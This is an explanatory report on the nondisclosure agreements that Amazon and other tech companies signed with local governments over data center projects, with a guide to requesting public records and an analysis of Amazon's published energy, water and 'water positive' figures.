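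### Orange County, Virginia, and northwest Louisiana

Orange County, Virginia, approved a rezoning for Wilderness Crossing, a 2,600-acre development that included data centers, but Amazon's interest came to light only through a lawsuit. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group, requested the related records and sued in October 2023 after the county withheld some of them. The group's president wrote to supporters that the county handed over the nondisclosure agreements one day before the hearing (Miller (2023), in *Breaking update on PEC’s VFOIA lawsuit against Orange County*). Ten local officials, including elected supervisors, had signed them "for the benefit of Amazon.com, Inc. and its affiliates".

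The Piedmont Environmental Council (2024) described the other records as showing that a state agency brokered the relationship between Amazon and the county, that Amazon wanted to deal only with officials who had signed nondisclosure agreements, and that someone at the county excluded planning commissioners who had specifically asked to take part. This is the plaintiff's account, and because the county gave in before the hearing, no judge ruled on whether it had broken the law. The public got the documents only after the lawsuit, when the rezoning had already happened.

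Louisiana used NDAs on a larger scale. Type Investigations and the Gulf States Newsroom obtained NDAs that at least 50 public officials had signed with the state's economic development agency since Governor Jeff Landry took office in 2024. No elected official had signed one with the agency in the previous governor's last four years. Some of the agreements were for projects other than data centers, including a steel mill and a golf tournament. For larger projects, companies often added their own NDAs.

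Abigail Whittington, who lives in Shreveport, heard in November 2025 that a data center might be coming. She asked the mayor and several state legislators about it, but none gave her an answer, and all of them had signed NDAs. The mayor, Tom Arceneaux, later said he had signed at the request of a company with a "major project", but he wouldn't name the company. On 2 February 2026 a speaker told a public meeting that NDAs left even local officials with "very limited access to information", according to Caddo Parish's *2.2.2026 Work Session Minutes* (2026).

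Three weeks later, Landry announced that Amazon would invest $12 billion in Caddo and Bossier parishes. Bossier Parish's *Amazon Announces Major Data Center Investment in Northwest Louisiana* (2026) said construction would begin "in the coming weeks". Danny McCormick, a Republican state representative whose district includes rural Caddo Parish, said he hadn't known about the project either. No one had asked him to sign an NDA, and he thought this was because they knew his opinion of such agreements.

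Residents of the area could debate one data center in public before the city approved it. In December, Shreveport's planning commission blocked a 2.8-million-square-foot data center at Resilient Technology Park, but the city council unanimously overturned that decision, The Center Square reported. The mayor of nearby Mooringsport and two other residents of the parish sued in January, and the city won. The Shreveport-Bossier Journal's *Court hearing held April 20 in challenge to Shreveport Amazon data center* (2026) identified the site as Amazon's and described the plaintiffs' main complaint as a lack of transparency about how it would operate.

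### How common the practice was

NBC News reviewed more than 30 data center proposals in 14 states. Kainz reported that in a majority of them, local officials had signed NDAs and worked with what appeared to be shell companies. Five elected officials in different counties said the agreements barred them from sharing information with constituents. The report gives no exact count and no explanation of how NBC chose the proposals. Reporters tend to hear about contested projects, so the sample may overrepresent secretive ones.

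The Virginia figure has a clearer method. Eric Bonds, a sociologist, and Viktor Newby, a student, sent records requests to every locality in the state with a proposed or existing data center. They found that 25 of 31 had at least one NDA with a data center company, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. News reports have since misreported the 31 localities as projects, deals or even officials. The study counts a county with a dozen data centers and one NDA only once, so it doesn't measure what share of projects involved an NDA.

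Bonds told Kainz the count was probably low, because some governments may not treat an NDA as a public record that they have to keep or disclose. It could also be too high, because some of the agreements may have nothing to do with data centers. *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* (Uphaus, 2024) reported that when the research team studied the Fredericksburg area in 2024, it noted that Amazon might have signed some of its NDAs there for warehouses. Even so, 25 out of 31 is high enough that a Virginia resident should assume there was an NDA until the county shows otherwise.

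Officials can also keep a project secret without signing an NDA. Wisconsin Watch found NDAs in four of the state's seven major pending data center projects and secrecy in the other three. In DeForest, a suburb of Madison, officials worked on a proposed $12 billion data center for months before telling the public.

### The reasons companies give

The most candid reason given for the secrecy is the price of land. A Visa executive said at an industry event in May 2026 that once the seller knows who is buying, "the price goes up exponentially" (Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*). Secrecy therefore saves the company money at the seller's expense, and in Pima County the seller was the public. Beale agreed to pay the appraised value, about $72,000 an acre. Amazon's name might not have raised that price, but the supervisors who approved it had no chance to find out. This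 reason also no longer applies once the company has a binding option on the land, whereas the Pima agreement ran for years.

Competition is a better argument for secrecy early on, because a rival that hears about a site with enough power and water could take the land or the utility capacity first. By June 2025, however, any rival could read the location, acreage and estimated cost of Project Blue in the county's press release, though the NDA still kept Amazon's name secret.

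Companies also use secrecy against the governments they negotiate with. Susan Bourgeois, who runs Louisiana's economic development agency, told Type Investigations that a company scouting several states doesn't want Louisiana to know what Mississippi is offering. Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026) noted that NDAs and shell companies can help developers get better deals on land and subsidies, or play locations against each other. A county that signs an NDA for the sake of "competitiveness" may give up the information it needs to bargain well.

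Data centers contain trade secrets, such as cooling designs and the layout of equipment. North Carolina law lets a county withhold these if the company marks them as confidential. Amazon's standard wording went further and covered unmarked information that someone "reasonably" should have considered confidential. This provision appeared in its agreements with Fredericksburg in 2018, Stafford County in 2018 and 2020, and Pima in 2023. The first three agreements used identical language, and the Pima agreement repeated much of it. Some companies also claim that the amount of water or electricity they use is a trade secret. As of June 2026, a case before the Virginia Court of Appeals could decide that question for water in Virginia.

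Of the reasons for secrecy, security explains the agreements least well. The industry long believed that data centers are harder to attack if attackers don't know about them, and some details, such as the position of guard posts, don't need to be public. But the Pima agreement would have lapsed by March 2028 at the latest, just as the campus was filling with servers. An NDA meant to protect a working data center would start when the building opens.

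Wes Cummins, chief executive of the developer Applied Digital, says in Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* that his company uses nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) mainly to prevent insider trading. Plans for a new campus can be "material non-public information", meaning information that would move a company's share price if investors knew it, and an official who bought shares or tipped off a friend could break the law without realizing it. Cummins admits that NDAs feel "sneaky to people".

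His argument is much stronger for Applied Digital than for Amazon. Applied Digital's campus in Rapides Parish, Louisiana, will cost $3.6 billion, which is very large for a company of its size. Project Blue had about the same price, but that was less than 3% of Amazon's capital spending in 2025. A company could address this concern with a short agreement not to trade on the plans or tip off others before the announcement. It doesn't need officials to stay silent at a public hearing, because what they say there becomes public and is no longer inside information.

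Some officials argue that NDAs let more of them take part in discussions. "We use NDAs to be more forthcoming," Bourgeois said, and the Mason County attorney told Kainz that signing was the only way for elected officials to stay informed. This is probably true for those who sign. In Pima County, though, the agreement kept the company's name even from county staff, and in Orange County, planning commissioners asked to join the talks but couldn't.

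Not all large projects need an NDA. In West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, the parish president, Kenny Havard, refused to use NDAs for a $10 billion data center. The parish posted its water and power agreements, land appraisals and the signed deal on its website. Residents still worry about water, noise and tax breaks, but they can look up what the parish gave away. Other companies might not accept those terms. At an Ohio legislative hearing in June 2026, Amazon, Google and Meta told lawmakers that NDAs were still necessary and declined to give them up. Four months later, Amazon announced that it no longer used them with government agencies.

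## What ending the agreements changes and how to check it

Garman addressed secrecy in a single sentence, quoted by WSOC TV, where he wrote that Amazon no longer uses nondisclosure agreements "with government agencies we work with on our projects". He gave no date for the change. Amazon was still defending the agreements to Ohio lawmakers in June, so it must have stopped using them in the four months before the announcement.

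A county supervisor who hasn't signed a nondisclosure agreement can tell a neighbor that Amazon called, and how much water it asked about, without fearing a lawsuit. But ending the agreements doesn't require the supervisor to tell the neighbor anything, and it doesn't change the records laws that let a county keep documents closed.

Amazon also made looser promises about openness. It hosts open houses near its sites, according to the Associated Press' *Amazon to Invest $1B into Data Center Communities Amid Backlash* (2026), and it will "encourage open dialogue" by sharing its plans early, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is spending $1 billion to win over towns* (2026). "Early" is vague. *While data centers boom in Texas, their plans stay shrouded in secrecy* (Goldenstein and Foxhall, The Texas Tribune, 2026) reports that Crusoe, a developer building a huge data center in Abilene, Texas, told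 state grid officials this year that it typically begins local outreach only after it has secured the land. By then, a county has already lost some of its bargaining power.

Some officials argue that companies tell them more under an NDA. If so, Amazon might tell counties less until late in the process once it ends the agreements. A resident can check for this by comparing the date Amazon first contacted the county with the date the county learned how much water and power the project would need.

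### Agreements that Amazon had already signed

The day after the announcement, Novaknown reported that Amazon had not said whether it would release agencies from their existing agreements. Pima County's agreement could last until March 2028. Amazon's name is already public there, but the agreement covers far more than that, so a county employee who knows what AWS wanted in 2023 still has a reason not to disclose it.

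Amazon's promise to "no longer use" NDAs could be read to cover existing agreements, since holding an official to an NDA is a way of using it. But Amazon could just as easily reply that it meant only that it would sign no new ones. A short letter from Amazon releasing each agency would settle this. Any county that has signed an NDA can ask for such a letter, and should get one, because a blog post by the head of AWS may not be enough to end a contract.

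A smaller ambiguity is the word "agencies". In Orange County, Virginia, individual officials signed nondisclosure agreements, and an elected supervisor is not an agency. Relying on that distinction would look terrible, so Amazon probably won't. Local economic development groups are a more likely problem. Many counties leave business recruitment to a nonprofit corporation or a chamber of commerce, which may know about a project months before the county board does. Whether such a group counts as a government agency depends on how it was set up and who funds it.

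### How a project could still stay secret

*Consultants.* Amazon is developing a $10 billion campus called Project Eagle near Boling, Texas, a town of fewer than 400 people in Wharton County. County officials signed an NDA with VisionFirst Advisors, a consulting firm that has worked with Amazon before, according to CRE Daily's *Amazon’s $10B Houston Data Center Project Hits Snags*, which drew on Houston Chronicle reporting. The NDA has made it hard for residents to learn more about the project.

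If the agreement is only between the county and VisionFirst, Amazon can truthfully say that it has no NDA with Wharton County. Novaknown reported that WIRED asked Amazon whether its new policy covers contractors who negotiate on its behalf, and that Amazon didn't answer. This is the most serious gap in the promise, because companies routinely send consultants to look for sites, and a consultant's NDA keeps officials from talking just as Amazon's own would.

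Amazon's name appeared in at least one public record despite the NDA. A construction filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists Amazon Data Services as the owner of a new 189,060-square-foot data center building on Eaglewood Road in Boling, estimated to cost $300 million. Anyone who knew to search that register could have found the owner. But the filing omits details that worry neighbors, such as where the cooling water will come from. The published power figure is also hard to interpret. CRE Daily puts peak demand at up to 75 megawatts, which is low for a campus of ten buildings, and adds that Amazon hasn't settled its total needs.

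Amazon's October 2026 promise doesn't apply to an NDA signed by a separate developer, even if that developer later leases the building to Amazon. In March 2026 Amazon advertised for a senior data center construction manager in Lusby, in Calvert County, Maryland, where residents hadn't heard of any approved data center. In the following weeks they learned that a county commissioner, Earl Hance, had signed an NDA with the company Rowan Green Data a year earlier, according to The BayNet's *In The Data Center Boom, Secrecy Poses The Greatest Threat*. The job advertisement doesn't prove that Rowan was working with Amazon.

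Local governments commonly sign NDAs with data center developers. Uphaus reported that students found local governments around Fredericksburg, Virginia, had signed them with Amazon, Quantum Loophole, DataBank, CloudHQ, Hyperland and CleanArc. These agreements often covered the development's size and its demand for energy and water.

*State agencies.* In Louisiana, many officials signed NDAs with the state's economic development agency. Michigan Public reported that, by August 2026, records requests had turned up at least 54 agreements signed by Louisiana elected officials. Amazon can't cancel an agreement between a mayor and the state, but it could tell the state that it doesn't want officials silenced on its behalf.

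*Utilities.* The promise should cover city-owned utilities and public water authorities, because they are government bodies. Investor-owned power companies and cooperatives are not, so Amazon can still sign an NDA with one that will build the project's power lines. That company knows the project's electricity demand before almost anyone else. In Texas, the grid operator, ERCOT, treats data about individual projects as private and publishes only totals.

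Amazon's wording doesn't stop the company, or someone buying for it, from asking a private landowner, such as a farmer, to sign an NDA. This is easier to defend than silencing a public official, because a landowner doesn't owe the neighbors an explanation. But residents may hear nothing while a company buys up the land around them.

Public records laws can let a government black out parts of a document even when it has signed no NDA. WSB-TV found pages of redactions in a Google agreement with a Georgia water authority. Amazon hasn't promised to stop asking for trade-secret protection, which some companies claim even for their water use.

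Other contracts can also contain confidentiality clauses. A water agreement, a tax abatement or a development agreement may require the county to keep "proprietary" information private. A resident who asks only for nondisclosure agreements could miss these clauses.

### How the other companies' policies compare

Microsoft's policy came before Amazon's and is clearer about existing agreements. In March 2026, Microsoft announced that it was terminating its active NDAs worldwide. *Secret's Out* (McIntyre, 2026) reported on the terminations while they were still under way. A resident can therefore ask a county for the termination letter. Microsoft is also more candid about what it will keep confidential. Rima Alaily, who leads Microsoft's legal work on infrastructure, said the company would continue to use NDAs in private land deals and would protect its trade secrets and data center designs,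 according to GeekWire.

Alaily said that NDAs would no longer be Microsoft's "default mechanism", which isn't quite a promise never to use one. Amazon's wording is stronger on this point because it doesn't include "default". But Microsoft's policy is much better on old agreements, which matters more for a county that signed one in 2024.

Google had joined Amazon and Microsoft by November, when WSB-TV reported that the three companies planned to "end or phase out" NDAs with local governments. Phasing them out could be much slower than ending them, because a company could let each agreement expire, which might take five years. A county negotiating with Google should ask when the company will stop signing NDAs and whether it will cancel those it has already signed. The answer affects many projects in Georgia alone, where 331 data centers are planned, under construction or operating, according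 to Focal News' *Amazon, Microsoft, Google to end NDAs with local governments on data centers* (2026).

Meta and Oracle were not among the three, and Meta was still defending NDAs in Ohio in June. The American Economic Liberties Project (2025), an anti-monopoly group, named Google, Meta and Amazon as users of broad NDAs. Of those companies, only Meta has not since moved away from NDAs.

Meta has also kept its name out of votes by using subsidiaries. Goldenstein and Foxhall found that it negotiated tax abatements worth millions of dollars in Fort Worth and El Paso through Winner, LLC and Wurldwide, LLC. Both are registered in Delaware, where companies don't have to disclose their owners. Fort Worth approved its incentive agreement before the public knew the company was Meta, and city and economic leaders said an NDA barred them from discussing the details.

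Oracle signed the White House pledge in March, but that pledge was about electricity. A county should assume an Oracle project may come with an NDA until Oracle says otherwise.

### What governments have done

On 30 September 2026, two days before Amazon announced its change, Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle about their use of NDAs. He asked about agreements that hide public subsidies and special exemptions from tax, environmental and zoning laws, according to the House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin Probes Big Tech's Use of Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2026).

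Amazon had probably already made its decision when Raskin's letters arrived, because two days is very little time for a company to design a policy and a $1 billion program. The companies were free not to reply, since Raskin wrote as the leader of the committee's minority, which cannot issue subpoenas. The most useful reply would be a list of the agreements still in force.

By 1 October there was also a bipartisan House bill on the subject and a ban in Pennsylvania, according to The Business Index's *Big Tech's Secret AI Data Center Deals Have Become a Political Liability* (2026). The House bill will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to start again. Pennsylvania residents should check which bodies the ban covers, since a rule for state agencies would not necessarily bind a township.

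Lawmakers in New York, Michigan, Indiana and Illinois have introduced bills to ban NDAs in economic development projects. None had passed when the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, compiled *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* in the first half of 2026. Bills still pending in New York and Michigan will lapse when the two-year sessions there end at the close of December, and those in Illinois will lapse when its session ends in January.

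Texas has focused on getting data centers to disclose information rather than on ending NDAs. In the audit he ordered in August, Governor Greg Abbott said the state should turn down data centers that don't tell it who owns them, what tax breaks they will get, and how much power and water they will use. His office did not answer when Goldenstein and Foxhall asked whether the public would see any of this information. At least 34 Texas counties have formally asked the state to make more information available, and the legislature meets in January.

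Two local governments have already restricted NDAs, and a county of any size could copy their rules. The board of Big Rapids Township, Michigan, barred its employees and elected officials from signing NDAs on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding. In Pima County, Arizona, the supervisors required all NDAs to expire 90 days before any vote by a county body, and required the county to disclose the details of the project.

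That rule would have required disclosure by 19 March 2025 for the Pima supervisors' June vote on Project Blue. The county's staff knew that the company was AWS, so residents would have had three months to consider living near an Amazon data center. The rule would help less if a developer told the county that it hadn't chosen a tenant yet, as developers often can. A county could address this by requiring developers to name every company they have discussed the site with.

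The big advantage of these local rules over Amazon's promise is that they bind the official rather than the company, so they apply whether the person asking for secrecy works for Amazon, a consultant or a shell company. A county board can usually adopt one at an ordinary meeting.

The industry objects that towns with such rules will lose projects. Brandon Shelby, a lawyer who advises Texas cities on economic development, told Goldenstein and Foxhall that every such project in the state involves some confidentiality and that "Nothing would get done without it". That is harder to believe now that Microsoft and Amazon have said they can manage without NDAs. Nick Myers, who chairs Arizona's utility commission, said in April that NDAs are an important part of business but that data centers sometimes "go overboard", according to Bisnow.

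### How to request the records

A resident can check Amazon's promise by sending a letter or email to a public office. State laws differ. Virginia, for example, guarantees access only to its own citizens and some news media. The following steps should work in most states.

1. *Ask out loud first.* At a public meeting, ask the board whether any official or employee has signed a confidentiality agreement about a data center, and with whom. This costs nothing and puts the answer in the minutes. In Hood County, Texas, the minutes record that a city development official told commissioners an NDA prevented her from answering their questions about a company that wanted a tax break. The commissioners had given the unnamed company a letter of support, and after a public outcry they withdrew it unanimously.
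2. *Send the request to every body that might have signed.* In Pima County the procurement director signed, so a search of the board's own files might have turned up nothing. Try the county, the city, the economic development office, the water authority, any publicly owned electric utility and the state's development agency.
3. *Ask for the promise of secrecy, whatever its title.* Leave Amazon's name out of the main request, because the document may not contain it.
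4. *Make a separate request for correspondence.* Emails take longer to search and may cost money, and they can hold up the short document that matters most.

The request itself can be brief:

> Under the state public-records law, I request copies of these records, dated 1 January 2023 or later:
>
> 1. Every agreement, letter, email or contract clause in which Example County, or any of its officials, employees or agents, promised to keep information about a proposed data center confidential, whoever the other party is.
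> 2. Every amendment, extension, termination or release of such a promise, and every notice sent under one.
>
> Please include records about projects that have only a code name. If you withhold any part of a record, please cite the law that allows this and release the rest.

The early start date is meant to catch old agreements that Amazon may not have released. Someone who only wants to test the new promise can start from 3 October 2026.

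The office may have to warn the company before answering a resident's request, as Pima County did, so the resident should send it well ahead of any vote.

### When an office refuses

Because an NDA can't override a public-records law, the office needs a reason that the law itself provides. These are the likely ones:

| Reason given | When it is strongest | What to ask next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company is still choosing a site | Before any announcement or vote | When does this protection end? In Texas, an incentive offer loses its protection once there is an agreement. |
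| Trade secret | For cooling designs and equipment layouts | Who claimed it, and for which lines? Georgia requires the company to attach a sworn statement. |
| Customer's utility account | For monthly bills and meter readings | What is the most water or power that the contract allows? |
| Security | For floor plans and guard posts | How would the company's name help an attacker? |
| Legal advice or a lawsuit | For letters between the county and its lawyers | Can you release the agreement itself, which both sides have already seen? |

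Goldenstein and Foxhall reported that some Texas city water suppliers have refused records requests by citing a state law that lets them withhold an individual customer's account information. But the city council has often approved a contract that sets the maximum supply, and that contract is a separate record from the customer's bill.

Virginia has an unusual public-records exemption for proprietary information that a business gave voluntarily under a promise of confidentiality. If Amazon stops asking for such promises, counties there will find this exemption harder to use. If they keep citing it for new Amazon projects, residents should ask to see the promise.

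A refusal to release records is not always final. In Texas, an agency that wants to withhold records generally has ten business days to ask the attorney general for a ruling, and the requester can send comments. The state's utility commission went to the attorney general when The Texas Tribune asked for the results of a survey on data centers' water use. Elsewhere, a resident may be able to appeal to a state records office, but in many states the only real remedy is a lawsuit.

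Other public filings can reveal some details of a planned data center. Mason McCallister, a realtor in Bells, Texas, saw survey markers near his home and could find no announcement or agenda item about them. He searched property records, mapped the companies making contracts with nearby landowners, and found a power plant permit whose applicant had the same address as a developer, Black Mountain. He then drove 100 miles to a town hall where Black Mountain's chief executive confirmed that the company was exploring a data center near McCallister's home. All this took months, so searching records is a poor substitute for disclosure by the county. But an Amazon subsidiary's name may appear in deeds, air permits and state construction filings.

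### What would show that Amazon broke its promise

The clearest evidence against Amazon's statement would be an NDA that a government agency signed after 2 October 2026 with Amazon or a company it controls. *Inside the Suits* would count any county's NDA with a developer, which is slightly too broad because an NDA with an independent developer wouldn't contradict the statement. A resident who finds an unfamiliar company on an NDA can check the site's deed or permit for the name of an Amazon company.

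Extending an old agreement would be nearly as clear, since Amazon would have to sign again. So would a letter from Amazon warning an official not to break an agreement made before October. A confidentiality clause in a new water or tax contract is harder to judge. Amazon can reasonably say that its promise doesn't cover a clause protecting the design of a cooling system. But if the clause stops officials from naming the company or giving its total water use, it works as an NDA, and Amazon has effectively broken its promise.

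A new NDA involving a consultant, like the one in Wharton County, would probably be allowed under Amazon's wording, but it would also show that the wording does very little for residents. A reporter who finds one should ask Amazon whether it knew about the agreement.

A county's answer that it has no such records is only weak evidence that Amazon is keeping its word. The official who signed may have kept the only copy, or the agreement may be with the state. Asking many places at once, as Bonds and Newby did in Virginia, would give stronger evidence. Someone could send the same requests again in late 2027 and count only the agreements that Amazon, its subsidiaries or its consultants signed after the announcement.

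## What annual energy and water figures can show

Officials who are free to discuss a project still need data about it. Amazon has promised annual figures on its energy use, its water use and its share of carbon-free power, which comes from sources such as wind, solar and nuclear plants.

### What Amazon published before October

Ten days before Garman's post, Amazon's chief sustainability officer, Kara Hurst, said the company would try to be more open about the environmental effects of its data centers, as Angelo reported in *‘Hold us accountable’ on data centers, Amazon sustainability chief says* (2026). By then Amazon had published or promised most of this information.

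AWS first released a global water-efficiency ratio in 2022, and in an early edition of its *Water Positive Methodology* it promised to update the ratio every year. In its *Sustainability Report 2025 AWS Summary*, published in July 2026, Amazon promised to report the carbon-free percentage "in the future". Amazon's company-wide energy use was also public by then. It exceeded New Zealand's in 2025, according to Hale's *Amazon reveals it used more energy than New Zealand in 2025* (2026).

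In June, Amazon disclosed that its data centers had withdrawn about 2.5 billion gallons of water in 2025, which Quartz (2026) called its first public accounting of the total. Latitude Media noted that Google, Meta and Microsoft had reported such totals since at least 2020, and that Amazon gave no tables for earlier years. In Trellis' *Behind Amazon’s industry-leading water efficiency score*, Brandon Oyer of AWS explained the change by saying that communities want more transparency, but added that "efficiency is the metric to focus on", though a town with a limited water supply would care more about the total.

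The main change under the October promise is that Amazon would publish a water total every year, where so far it has published only one. It could also report an energy total for data centers alone, separate from its warehouses and offices.

Capelouto and Inside the Suits both describe the promise without mentioning any breakdown by state or site. Until Amazon says otherwise, a county should expect global totals. Amazon could easily publish regional water figures. According to its method for customer reports, AWS already calculates withdrawals for individual regions, such as Ohio and Frankfurt, to tell cloud customers how much water their computing used. Microsoft has promised regional water figures for the US.

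### Two ratios and what they leave out

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures how much energy a data center spends on anything besides computing:

PUE = total energy the facility uses ÷ energy its computers use

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) measures water against the same computing energy:

WUE = liters of water ÷ kilowatt-hours its computers use

Suppose a building's computers use 10,000 kilowatt-hours in an hour, and its fans, lights and other equipment use another 1,400. Its PUE is 11,400 ÷ 10,000, or 1.14. If it takes in 1,200 liters of water in that hour, its WUE is 1,200 ÷ 10,000, or 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour. Both ratios match Amazon's global averages for 2025.

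Amazon reports water withdrawal, which AWS defines as all the water it takes from any source, including rainwater and treated wastewater, even if it later returns it. Water consumption is the part that isn't returned, mostly because it evaporates. If a building takes 100 gallons, loses 75 to evaporation and sends 25 to the sewer, it has withdrawn 100 and consumed 75. Withdrawal is always at least as large as consumption, so Amazon has chosen the measure that makes its water use look higher.

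Both ratios are good, at least on average. Amazon puts the average PUE for public cloud companies at 1.25. It puts the data center industry's average WUE at 0.84, seven times its own, although Quartz noted that Amazon calculated that average itself. Trellis gives Microsoft's WUE as 0.27 and says Google hasn't published one.

But a data center with a low PUE can still use an enormous amount of power. Amazon's campus in northern Indiana is designed for 2.2 gigawatts, according to the June interview with Oyer that Amazon published. At a PUE of 1.14, a site drawing that much would use about 270 megawatts for cooling and other overhead.

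PUE can also get worse when a data center cuts its electricity use. If new chips reduce the computers' use in the example from 10,000 to 8,000 kilowatt-hours and the other equipment still uses 1,400, the building uses 18% less electricity, but its PUE rises to 1.18.

### Saving water can cost electricity

Evaporating a liter of water absorbs roughly 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat and uses very little electricity. An operator can avoid using water by running chillers instead, which work like large air conditioners. Amazon says it uses no cooling water in some of its driest regions, including the Middle East, South Africa and India, which gives those sites an excellent water usage effectiveness (WUE).

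On a hot afternoon, a chiller might need a quarter of a kilowatt-hour of electricity for each kilowatt-hour of heat it removes. For a site with 100 megawatts of computers, that means about 25 megawatts of extra demand when air conditioning elsewhere is also running. Yet if the chillers ran for a tenth of the year, annual PUE would rise by only about 0.025. A county negotiating to limit water use should therefore ask the electric utility how much a dry cooling design would add to peak demand. Amazon makes the same argument in its own favor, saying that evaporative cooling relieves the grid most in peak summer conditions.

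Some measures save water without this drawback. Trellis reports that Amazon let its server halls get warmer, so the cooling equipment starts only when the temperature passes 85 degrees Fahrenheit. On one campus, this halved water use compared with an identical design set to a lower temperature.

### Working from the ratios to the totals

Amazon's published figures already allow a rough estimate of its data centers' energy use. The data centers withdrew 9.4 billion liters (2.5 billion gallons) of water in 2025. Dividing that by 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour gives about 78 billion kilowatt-hours for the computers, and multiplying by 1.14 gives about 89 billion for the buildings as a whole, enough to power more than eight million American homes for a year. The estimate assumes that the water total and the two ratios cover the same sites, which Amazon's documents don't make clear. The annual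 report should replace this estimate with a reported figure.

Amazon's WUE fell 20% between 2024 and 2025, from 0.15 to 0.12, but water withdrawals at the sites it owns and operates fell only 2%. The computers must have used roughly a fifth more energy, which offset nearly all the water saving from the lower WUE.

The 2% also excludes leased sites, which are a large part of the business. *Amazon Data Centers Consumed 2.5 Billion Gallons of Water in 2025* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that AWS owned about 28.4 million square feet of data center and office space in 2025 and leased a similar amount. The 2.5 billion gallons includes leased sites, but Amazon published no separate figure or trend for them. If Amazon put more of its growth into leased buildings, its owned sites could keep improving while total water use rose.

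A global total can hide large regional changes. AWS withdrew 263 million gallons of water in Northern Virginia in 2025, about a tenth of its world total. Trellis reports that this was 42% less than the year before, which implies a drop of about 190 million gallons from about 453 million in 2024. But withdrawals across all of Amazon's owned sites fell by only 2%, or 51 million gallons at most. If the Virginia figures also describe owned sites, withdrawals at the rest of those sites rose by about 140 million gallons, and nobody outside the company can tell which towns supplied the extra water.

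### An average building and a hot day

The total of 2.5 billion gallons a year is 6.85 million a day. Dividing that by the 13,000 gallons a day that Garman gave for Amazon's average data center yields about 530 data centers, which is plausible if Amazon counts each building separately. In that case, a resident can estimate a local campus's water use by multiplying 13,000 gallons by the number of buildings planned. A campus with ten average buildings would use up to 130,000 gallons a day.

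The average also spreads water use evenly over the year, but Amazon says its usual evaporative design needs water for less than 10% of the year, and Oyer expects 2 to 3% at the Indiana campus. WaterTechOnline's *Amazon reports industry-leading data center water efficiency* (2026) describes water cooling as starting at around 85 degrees. If an average building used its whole year's supply in a tenth of the year, it would draw 130,000 gallons on a day of continuous cooling, and the ten-building campus would draw 1.3 million gallons.

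A county can estimate a site's worst-case daily water use from its power capacity. Removing all the heat from 100 megawatts by evaporation takes about 930,000 gallons over 24 hours. A real site usually needs less because nights are cooler and outside air removes some of the heat, though operators also have to drain some water to keep minerals from building up. By this measure, a 500-megawatt campus could need more than four million gallons on an extreme day, even if its yearly average looked modest.

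Water utilities have to size their pipes, pumps and treatment plants for peak days, which tend to come in dry spells, when residents are watering gardens and rivers are low. Amazon reports that 22% of withdrawals at its leased and owned data centers were in regions with high or extremely high water stress, where demand is large compared with the renewable supply. That could be as much as 550 million gallons a year. A figure for each region would be far more useful than the percentage.

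### What "water positive" means

Amazon's goal for 2030 is to be "water positive", returning more water to communities than its data centers use. It reports being 75% of the way there. Amazon's *Water Positive Methodology* (2026) gives the formula:

Water positive % = (reused water + replenished water) ÷ (total withdrawal − water from sustainable sources) × 100

Reused water is cooling water that Amazon passes on to others, such as farmers. Sustainable sources are recycled wastewater and rain that Amazon collects on its sites. Replenished water makes up nearly all of the top line, and most of it never passes through a data center.

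Amazon pays for projects that restore watersheds, fix leaking pipes, help farmers irrigate with less water or connect homes to clean water. It counts the water each project saves or supplies. In Mississippi, Oyer said, better irrigation should cut farms' withdrawals by 150 million gallons a year. Projects in Mexico to fix aging, leaky infrastructure should save more than 2.5 billion liters. These projects are worthwhile, but "returned" overstates what they do. For example, some of the water from a leaking pipe was already soaking back into the ground.

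The rules behind the count are reasonably strict. A project counts only if it wouldn't happen without Amazon's money, and Amazon looks for benefits that last at least ten years. Outside experts estimate the volumes, many of them with models because a restored wetland can't be metered. Amazon's own internal auditors may do the yearly check on its overall claim.

The location of water replenishment projects matters more to a host county. Amazon prefers projects in the same small river basin as the data center but allows a larger area when nothing closer is "reasonably available". It aims to be water positive worldwide and also within each water-scarce basin where it withdraws more than 25 million gallons a year. Five average Amazon data centers use slightly less than that, so a town in a water-scarce basin could host five and have no local target. Towns outside those basins have no local target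 however many data centers they host. Amazon's *Water Replenishment Project Portfolio* (2025) listed 35 projects, and anyone can check it for one nearby.

The goal doesn't limit how much water Amazon uses, either. In June, Amazon said it had announced more than 50 projects that should eventually return 5.8 billion gallons a year. That is more than twice what its data centers withdrew in 2025, so Amazon could double its withdrawals and still call itself water positive.

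### The 75% does not follow from the published volumes

In its summary for 2025, Amazon reports withdrawing 9.4 billion liters of water and returning the same amount. It also reports that using reclaimed water saved 849 million liters of drinking water. Amazon's formula then gives 9.4 ÷ (9.4 − 0.85), or 110%, which would mean the company reached its 2030 goal five years early.

For the figure to be 75%, Amazon must have returned about 6.4 billion liters. That fits Latitude Media's report that Amazon said it returned two-thirds of the water, since 6.4 is 68% of 9.4. It leaves about three billion liters of "returned" water that apparently didn't count toward the goal.

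The 2024 figures don't have this problem. In its summary for that year, Amazon reported 4.3 billion liters returned and 53% progress, which implies a plausible denominator of 8.1 billion liters. In 2025, the volume returned more than doubled, but progress rose only to 75%.

The 9.4 billion figure may have an innocent explanation. It may be the yearly rate that projects had reached by December rather than the amount they delivered over the twelve months. Amazon describes it both ways in the same document. Or it may include projects for a separate goal covering all of Amazon's operations in India, where the company says in *Water stewardship* that it returned 120% of the water it used. The 75% is at least the more modest claim. Amazon could clear this up by publishing the four numbers in the formula.

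Other Amazon documents are also inconsistent, usually for more ordinary reasons. The 33% below comes from an AWS fact sheet on Georgia (2026), and the worldwide comparison from Amazon's post announcing its 2025 results.

| Subject | One version | Another version | Probable reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improvement in WUE since 2024 | 20% | 33% | The 33% fits a WUE of 0.10, and Amazon reports 0.12 |
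| Improvement in WUE since 2021 | 52% | 60% | The same slip, since 60% also fits 0.10 |
| Water returned in 2025 | 9.4 billion liters | 9.3 billion liters | Rounding or a late revision |
| Share of water returned | Three gallons in four | Two-thirds | The larger share leaves reclaimed water out of the amount used |
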